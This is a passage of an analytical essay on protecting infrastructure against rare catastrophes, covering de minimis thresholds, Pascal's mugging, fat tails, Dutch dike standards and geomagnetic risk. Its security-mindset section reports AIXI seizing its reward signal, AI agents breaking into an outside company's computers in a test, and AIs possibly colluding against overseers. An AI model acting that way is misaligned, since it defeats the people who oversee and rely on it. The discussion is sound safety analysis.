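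A margin is protection beyond what is needed to stop today's in-scope attacker. It is the only one of these remedies that already works on the day a capability spreads, but the owner pays for it from the start and may never need it. The owner also has to assume that future attackers will be stronger versions of present ones, and a fence built to stop eight intruders instead of four is no better against a drone. Spare pumps and extra fuel avoid this problem because they help whatever form the attack takes.

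The alternative is a design that the owner can upgrade later. Suppose, with invented figures, that strengthening the pump hall during construction would cost $2 million. The utility could instead spend $200,000 on deeper foundations and spare land, then add the protection for $2.5 million if it is needed. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, waiting is cheaper if the need arises after more than about 11 years, and much cheaper if it never does. Without those preparations, the upgrade might cost $8 million or be impossible.

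This calculation leaves out attacks that might happen while the utility is building the upgrade. If one successful attack on a site could kill many people, that risk is a strong reason to build the margin at the start. Waiting is usually better for an ordinary pumping station with a second station as backup.

Upgrading is easier if the owner keeps equipment that becomes outdated quickly separate from the structure. France plans to give operators a catalogue of approved counter-drone systems, and its testing programme had listed 17 by October 2026. An operator can replace a jammer every few years without altering the building, as long as the building has enough power, clear views and roof space for the next one. The owner also has to protect the money and land reserved for upgrades, since a future manager may well turn an empty strip beside the pump hall into a car park.

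## Rare catastrophic threats and the limits of ignoring small probabilities

An owner who watches prices and new products can revise the scope of most threat models in time, but such monitoring doesn't help with a disaster that has never happened and might happen only once.

Suppose an attack on a national grid would cost $10 trillion. If its yearly probability is one in a million, the expected loss is $10 million a year. At one in ten thousand, it is $1 billion a year. A programme that prevented the whole loss for $200 million a year would be worth buying on the second estimate but not the first. It would break even at a yearly probability of one in 50,000.

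No record of past attacks can settle which estimate is right. A thousand years without an attack would be 90 per cent likely on the higher estimate and 99.9 per cent likely on the lower one, so even that record would barely help to choose between them. An analyst who finds the two equally plausible should use their average, about one in 20,000 a year, and buy the programme. But that average depends almost entirely on the higher estimate, which is a guess that someone had to judge worth including.

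### The case for a threshold

Many people would rather leave such threats out altogether. A de minimis threshold is a probability so low that a decision rule treats the risk as zero. The argument for having one runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can examine every possible disaster, because the list has no end.
2. People already ignore very small risks, such as the chance of dying today, and they seem reasonable to do so.
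3. If no probability is too small to count, anyone can control a decision by imagining a large enough loss.
4. So there must be some probability below which a decision-maker may treat a risk as zero.

The third premise comes from a puzzle that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day, and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance of repayment at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which makes the expected gain nearly 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet. A salesman could use the same trick on a utility by increasing the imagined loss whenever its managers doubted the story.

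In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton (2019) concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that this can mean refusing a trade that looks sensible. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9 per cent chance of working, then for one worth 100 years that is about 0.1 per cent less likely to work, and so on. Each swap looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the prize is immense and the chance of getting it is below one in a billion trillion.

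Any theory of choice must therefore accept one of three awkward results. A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of something vast enough. A timid theory sometimes allows a person to refuse an improvement of any size to avoid a slightly lower probability of a good outcome. A third kind of theory denies that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C.

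A threshold is a form of timidity, which Beckstead and Thomas also find hard to defend. In one of their examples, a machine has a one in ten chance of being switched on, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. A new version saves 10,000 lives but has a one in a hundred chance of failing and saving only 999. The next version saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it fails. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves an astronomical number of people or, if it fails, nobody. A timid theory can prefer the original machine to the last one, although every change was an obvious improvement.

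Nobody has solved this puzzle, but it matters less for infrastructure than it might seem. A yearly chance of one in a million adds up to about one in 17,000 over a structure's sixty-year life, which is hundreds of billions of times greater than the chance Pascal gave that the mugger would keep his promise. A threshold just high enough to exclude the mugger would still include almost every threat that engineers argue about.

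### Arbitrary limits, added risks and split risks

Proposed thresholds for ignoring small probabilities differ enormously, and the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon's is 200 billion times Monton's. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists one in 10,000 from Buffon, one in 144,768 from Condorcet and one in 2 quadrillion from Monton. Buffon took his figure from the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day. Applied to yearly risks, it would exclude the grid attack at one in 50,000, the probability at which protection starts to pay for itself. The choice of period is also arbitrary. Over fifty years, the same risk is about one in 1,000, which is above Buffon's threshold.

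Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, examine other ways to decide which risks are small enough to ignore. One is to ignore any man-made risk no greater than the natural risk of the same kind, but some natural risks, such as radon gas, are worth acting on. Deliberate attacks also have no natural level to compare with. The philosopher Martin Peterson defended a vague limit because it avoids the absurdity of ignoring a one in a million risk but not one slightly higher. Lundgren and Stefánsson answer that even a vague limit has to depend on how many people are exposed. A one in a million chance of death hardly matters to a village, but if everyone on Earth faced it, about 8,000 people would die.

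Lundgren and Stefánsson's main objection is that ignored risks add up. Suppose a country has 10,000 chemical works, each with slightly less than a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal attack in any year. Every owner does nothing because the risk falls below Buffon's threshold. The country should then expect about one such attack a year. If the government applies the threshold to the whole country instead, the risk is far too large to ignore. They conclude that the rule either lets people ignore near-certain deaths or requires somebody to add up all the risks to everyone, now and in the future, which no real person can do.

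The second half of that dilemma is too strong for infrastructure. A national regulator can't foresee everything, but it can add up the risks from 10,000 similar sites. If it does, however, it is dividing a limited amount of risk among owners and no longer treating any of it as zero.

Splitting a risk causes a related problem. Suppose the yearly chance of a grid collapse is one in 5,000, and an analyst divides it into ten scenarios, each with a chance of one in 50,000. A threshold of one in 10,000 then removes all ten, so describing the danger in more detail makes the grid appear safer. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair called tail discounting, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, whose combined probability is below the limit, except to break ties. Dividing an outcome then doesn't change the answer, but the rule still ignores the worst cases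 by design. Cibinel (2023) also argues that any precise version leads either to verdicts as extreme as Pascal's or to circular preferences.

A strict threshold also leads to bad decisions about cheap precautions. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine a committee choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one carries a tiny risk of cancer. A committee that counts the risk as zero has no reason to prefer the safer paint. By the same rule, an owner would have no reason to make a free change to a substation's layout to reduce such a risk.

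The de minimis principle still has defenders. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, report that the risk researchers Aven and Seif find it useful in practice. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, would choose which risks to ignore by how abnormal the event would be, not how improbable. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes known small chances, such as those in a fair lottery, from small degrees of belief that reflect ignorance, and gives a reason for rounding down the second kind. Most estimates of rare attacks are of the second kind. But evidence too weak to distinguish a probability of one in a million from zero is usually also too weak to distinguish one in a million from one in ten thousand, so ignorance is a poor reason to choose zero.

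A probability threshold is easiest to defend as a way to ration analysts' time. Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that people who accept a risk have first considered it, whereas a de minimis rule removes the risk before the analysis begins. An owner who accepts a risk can record the reasons and revisit them later.

### The dismal theorem

Earlier in Bostrom's dialogue, when the mugger offers money instead of magic, Pascal gives the better answer that the larger the promised sum, the less likely he is to receive it. This answer works if the probability falls faster than the stakes rise. The same condition determines whether rare catastrophes dominate a cost-benefit analysis. The table uses invented figures to show the expected yearly loss from five sizes of disaster. Each disaster is a hundred times less likely than the one a tenth its size in the middle column, but only five times less likely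 in the last column.

| Size of loss | Expected loss if probability falls quickly | Expected loss if probability falls slowly |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $1 million | $20 million |
| $100 billion | $100,000 | $40 million |
| $1 trillion | $10,000 | $80 million |
| $10 trillion | $1,000 | $160 million |

An analyst can stop after two or three rows of the middle column with almost no effect on the answer. In the last column, the largest disaster always matters most, so the answer depends on where the analyst stops.

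Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the second pattern results naturally from ignorance. We have seen too few extreme events to establish how likely they are, so anyone estimating the risks honestly has to allow for them. The result is a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Using 22 studies and a rough allowance for gases that warming itself would release, he estimated a 5 per cent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1 per cent chance that it would do so by more than 20°C. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain".

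Weitzman's dismal theorem combines a fat tail with a common assumption about human welfare, that each remaining dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. The expected value of a little extra wealth in the future is then infinite, and cost-benefit analysis gives no point at which to stop spending. To get a finite answer, Weitzman capped how much society would pay to reduce the risk of losing civilisation, much as economists value a small reduction in one person's risk of death. The recommended policy then depends heavily on the cap, and nobody knows what the cap should be.

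Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the conditions are too narrow to cover many uncertain situations. A fat tail isn't enough by itself, as Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows with a simplified version. Let α measure how strongly people dislike risk, and let k describe the tail, with a smaller k meaning a fatter one. The expected loss of welfare is finite as long as

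2 + k − α > 0

The loss is finite when k is 1.5 and α is 2.5, because the sum is 1, but infinite when k is 1 and α is 3.5, because the sum is −0.5. Nordhaus judged from the record of past economic disasters that the real tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply.

He also criticized the assumption about welfare. Under that assumption, the world would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of total ruin when prevention is extremely expensive. Finally, he noted that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing can prevent the worst outcome, its probability doesn't help anyone choose between the available measures.

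The infinite version of the theorem has little bearing on a grid or a dam, because the possible loss is enormous but limited. Weitzman's weaker point still applies, because the choice may depend on the part of the estimate with the least evidence. Nordhaus offers a practical test for this, using earthquakes as an example. A planner who considers only earthquakes with at least a one per cent chance each year might ban building within 100 metres of a fault. The planner then repeats the analysis for chances of 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on. Rarer earthquakes can safely be left out if the distance stays near 100 metres, but not if it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres.

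### How high to build a dike

Dutch engineers faced this problem after the North Sea flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. In 1956 the mathematician David van Dantzig published a calculation of how high a dike should be. He assumed that each extra metre costs about the same, k, and that the yearly chance of a flood falls exponentially with height. If p₀ is the present chance, V the loss in a flood, δ the discount rate and α the speed at which the chance falls, the best increase in height, x, minimises

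k × x + (p₀ × V / δ) × e^(−αx)

The first term is the cost of building and the second is the present value of all expected future losses. The total is lowest at the height where the last centimetre costs as much to build as it saves in expected losses. At that height, the yearly chance of a flood is δ × k / (α × V).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a dike now floods once a century, a flood would cost $20 billion, each metre added to the dike costs $100 million and cuts the chance of a flood tenfold, and the discount rate is 2 per cent. The total of building costs and expected flood losses is then lowest if the dike is raised by 2.4 metres, which cuts the chance of a flood to about one in 23,000 a year. If the present chance were ten times higher, the dike would need exactly one more metre, for $100 million. Guarding against a tenfold underestimate is therefore cheap, because each extra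 metre adds the same cost but cuts the risk tenfold.

A second metre of wall cuts the risk from flooding by a known factor, but not the risk from an attacker, who can go round it.

The Dutch government's Delta Committee adopted a design water level for the central coast with a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year. The committee extrapolated this figure from less than a century of tide records, which was reasonable because the same physical processes cause ordinary and extreme storm surges. Since 2017, Dutch law has instead limited the chance of flooding for each stretch of dike. By 2050, no one behind the main defences should face a yearly chance of dying in a flood greater than one in 100,000. Stretches that protect many people or much property must meet stricter limits, and the strictest, one in a million, applies to the stretch protecting the land around the Borssele nuclear plant.

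Dutch law combines two measures of danger that Khlaaf and Myers West trace to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Individual risk is a person's yearly chance of death, and societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many people. Starr recommended that nuclear power should never expose anyone to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000, ten times the Dutch figure for floods. He also thought experts should measure risks and elected governments should decide which are acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies now make that decision themselves.

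### Solar storms and electromagnetic pulse

The American grid has a much less demanding standard for solar storms, even though one could affect a continent. A solar storm disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and drives currents through long power lines. These currents can overheat transformers or make the voltage collapse. In March 1989, a solar storm blacked out Quebec for about nine hours, cutting off power to six million people.

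The grid standard TPL-007, which FERC approved in 2016, requires owners to study a geomagnetic storm expected about once a century. The storm's reference strength is an electric field of 8 volts per kilometre along the ground, which owners adjust for local rock and latitude. The latitude factor is 0.001 × e^(0.115L), where L is the geomagnetic latitude in degrees, so it is about 1 at 60 degrees and 0.31 at 50. If the study shows that the grid would fail, the owner must plan a remedy. A later version added a stronger, local disturbance of 12 volts per kilometre.

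A once-a-century geomagnetic storm has about a one in three chance of arriving during a transformer's forty-year life, so it is not a remote danger. NERC estimated the strength of such a storm from about twenty years of magnetic measurements in northern Europe. The storm of 1859, probably the strongest on record, may have exceeded that estimate. The Dutch protect their coast against an event a hundred times rarer, but they know what a higher dike costs and how much protection it adds. Grid owners know less about the cost and effect of protecting their equipment.

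If a nuclear weapon exploded high above the atmosphere, the slow part of its electromagnetic pulse would drive currents through power lines as a solar storm does, and the fast part could damage electronics. NERC has no comparable standard for this threat, and the two best-known American assessments disagree about its effects.

The EMP Commission, which Congress created in 2000, warned of a blackout that could last months or years. In 2017 it recommended planning for a slow pulse of 85 volts per kilometre, more than ten times the solar benchmark. Its chairman and chief of staff told Congress the same year that a year-long national blackout could kill up to 90 per cent of Americans. That figure is mostly a guess, because no modern country has had a comparable blackout.

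The Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities, reached a milder conclusion in 2019. It assumed a weaker slow pulse and found that one explosion could black out several states but would probably destroy few large transformers. The institute was more concerned about the fast pulse, because damage to protective electronics could make a blackout worse and slow recovery. Supporters of the commission objected that the institute had assumed too weak an attack.

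Both sides have a stake in the answer, since utilities would have to buy the protection and the commission's members had spent years campaigning for it. But they disagree mainly about how strong the pulse would be and what it would break, and researchers can test equipment in a laboratory. The probability of a nuclear attack is harder to estimate because, unlike a solar storm, it depends on a government's decision and its fear of retaliation. The attacker would also probably be an enemy state, and most owners leave that kind of threat to national defence. An owner can reasonably decline to build for the whole threat and still buy equipment that blocks slow currents, because it would also protect against solar storms.

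### The security mindset

Some AI safety researchers reject low probability altogether as a reason to ignore a threat. In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky notes that a bridge engineer has to find one design that stands up, whereas a cryptographer has to find one that survives every attack an opponent can think of. Surviving past attacks doesn't prove that the next will fail, so cryptographers presume that a new scheme is broken until it has withstood a long and determined effort to break it.

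Yudkowsky applies the same presumption to an AI system that may become more capable than its designers. The system only has to search hard for ways to score well on its given goal; it needn't be hostile. His example is AIXI, a theoretical AI that tries to get the largest possible reward signal. Its inventor imagined that people would teach it to behave by controlling the signal, but another researcher noticed that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal from them.

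A flaw's rarity offers little protection against an adversary that searches for it. Suppose one input in a trillion makes a program misbehave, and users enter a million random inputs a day. The flaw would appear about once in 2,700 years, so most engineers would ignore it. But a system that benefits from finding the flaw may find it in an afternoon by searching. AI agents have already broken into an outside company's computers during a test, which suggests that designers should take this kind of search seriously.

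The obvious objection to assuming that an AI can do anything is that such an adversary would defeat every design. Strong and weak safeguards would both fail, so an engineer would have no basis for choosing between them. An engineer designing a pumping station to withstand an army would have the same problem.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that the harm a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's present arsenal might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Barak expects many powerful AI systems to exist at once, and thinks people can survive a hostile one if defenders' systems have more computing power. He would also put more effort into detection than prevention, because an attacker who wants a forbidden answer from an AI model has to get past its refusals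 only once but has to escape notice on every attempt.

Barak's argument puts a useful limit on the adversary, but it relies on the defenders' systems being trustworthy. Yudkowsky thinks several advanced AIs might cooperate against the people relying on them. Detection helps only if somebody can act before the damage is done. Nagaraj and Lee prove that in their model no amount of monitoring can replace prevention against irreversible harm, but their proof covers only cases where a reviewer can't intercept the harmful action.

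The security mindset is most convincing as a way to look for faults. It requires only an adversary that searches better than the designers did, not an all-powerful one. It helps much less in deciding how much protection is enough.

### Between full resistance and neglect

An owner who can't stop a catastrophic attack can often limit the damage. Suppose engineers divide the grid into sections so that an attack costs $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion. This cuts the expected loss by 90 per cent whatever the attack's probability, and engineers can test whether the sections separate. The expected saving is $9 million a year if the annual probability is one in a million, and $900 million if it is one in ten thousand. If the division costs $5 million a year, it is worthwhile on either estimate. The NRC's aircraft impact rule for new reactors also aimed to limit the damage from an attack that owners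 didn't have to stop.

Limits of this kind also suit software. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional security expert advises a company planning to build trading drones. She asks whether each drone carries so little money that the company could repay every customer after a total loss, and whether staff check paper receipts every day. She also thinks that if a product can't hurt anyone, isn't connected to the internet and handles nothing valuable, it's reasonable to fix its faults as they appear.

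Owners can also prepare to recover, but they may underestimate the value of doing so if they ignore every threat below a probability threshold. Suppose a store of spare transformers would save $50 billion after a severe solar storm, an electromagnetic pulse or a coordinated attack, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year. Across all three threats, the store would save an average of $15 million a year. An analyst who considered each threat separately and ignored any with a yearly chance at or below one in 10,000 would count none of those savings and would never buy the store.

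Information can be worth buying when a decision depends on an uncertain number. In the opening example, a planner who gives equal weight to the two probabilities should pay $200 million a year for protection. If a study could show which probability was right, the planner would buy protection only if it was the higher one. The average yearly cost would then fall to $105 million, which is half of the $200 million for protection plus half of the $10 million expected loss on the lower estimate. The study is therefore worth up to $95 million a year. No study is likely to reveal a foreign government's intentions that precisely, but research on damage and repair times can be almost as useful, because the size of the loss matters as much as its probability.

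The remaining option is to leave the system unbuilt or remove its most dangerous part. Washington's Blue Plains sewage works used to keep railway tankers of chlorine gas, which could have spread over the city after an attack. Within months of 11 September 2001, the works switched to a safer chemical, so the guards no longer had to keep every attacker away from the tankers. Nagaraj and Lee similarly argue that if developers remove an AI system's ability to cause a particular disaster, that protection remains effective as attackers improve, whereas monitoring has to improve with them.

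Removing the dangerous part of a system means losing whatever it was good for. The sewage works had a substitute for chlorine, but a country that gives up a reactor or a dam also loses the electricity it produced. The expert in the dialogue concludes that the world would be better off without the drone company because its leader doesn't take security seriously. Her client answers that the leader won't stop or hand over control, and considers asking investors to fund a safer rival. A city that removes its own chlorine is safer whatever other cities do, but an AI developer that holds back a dangerous system may gain little if a rival releases a similar one.
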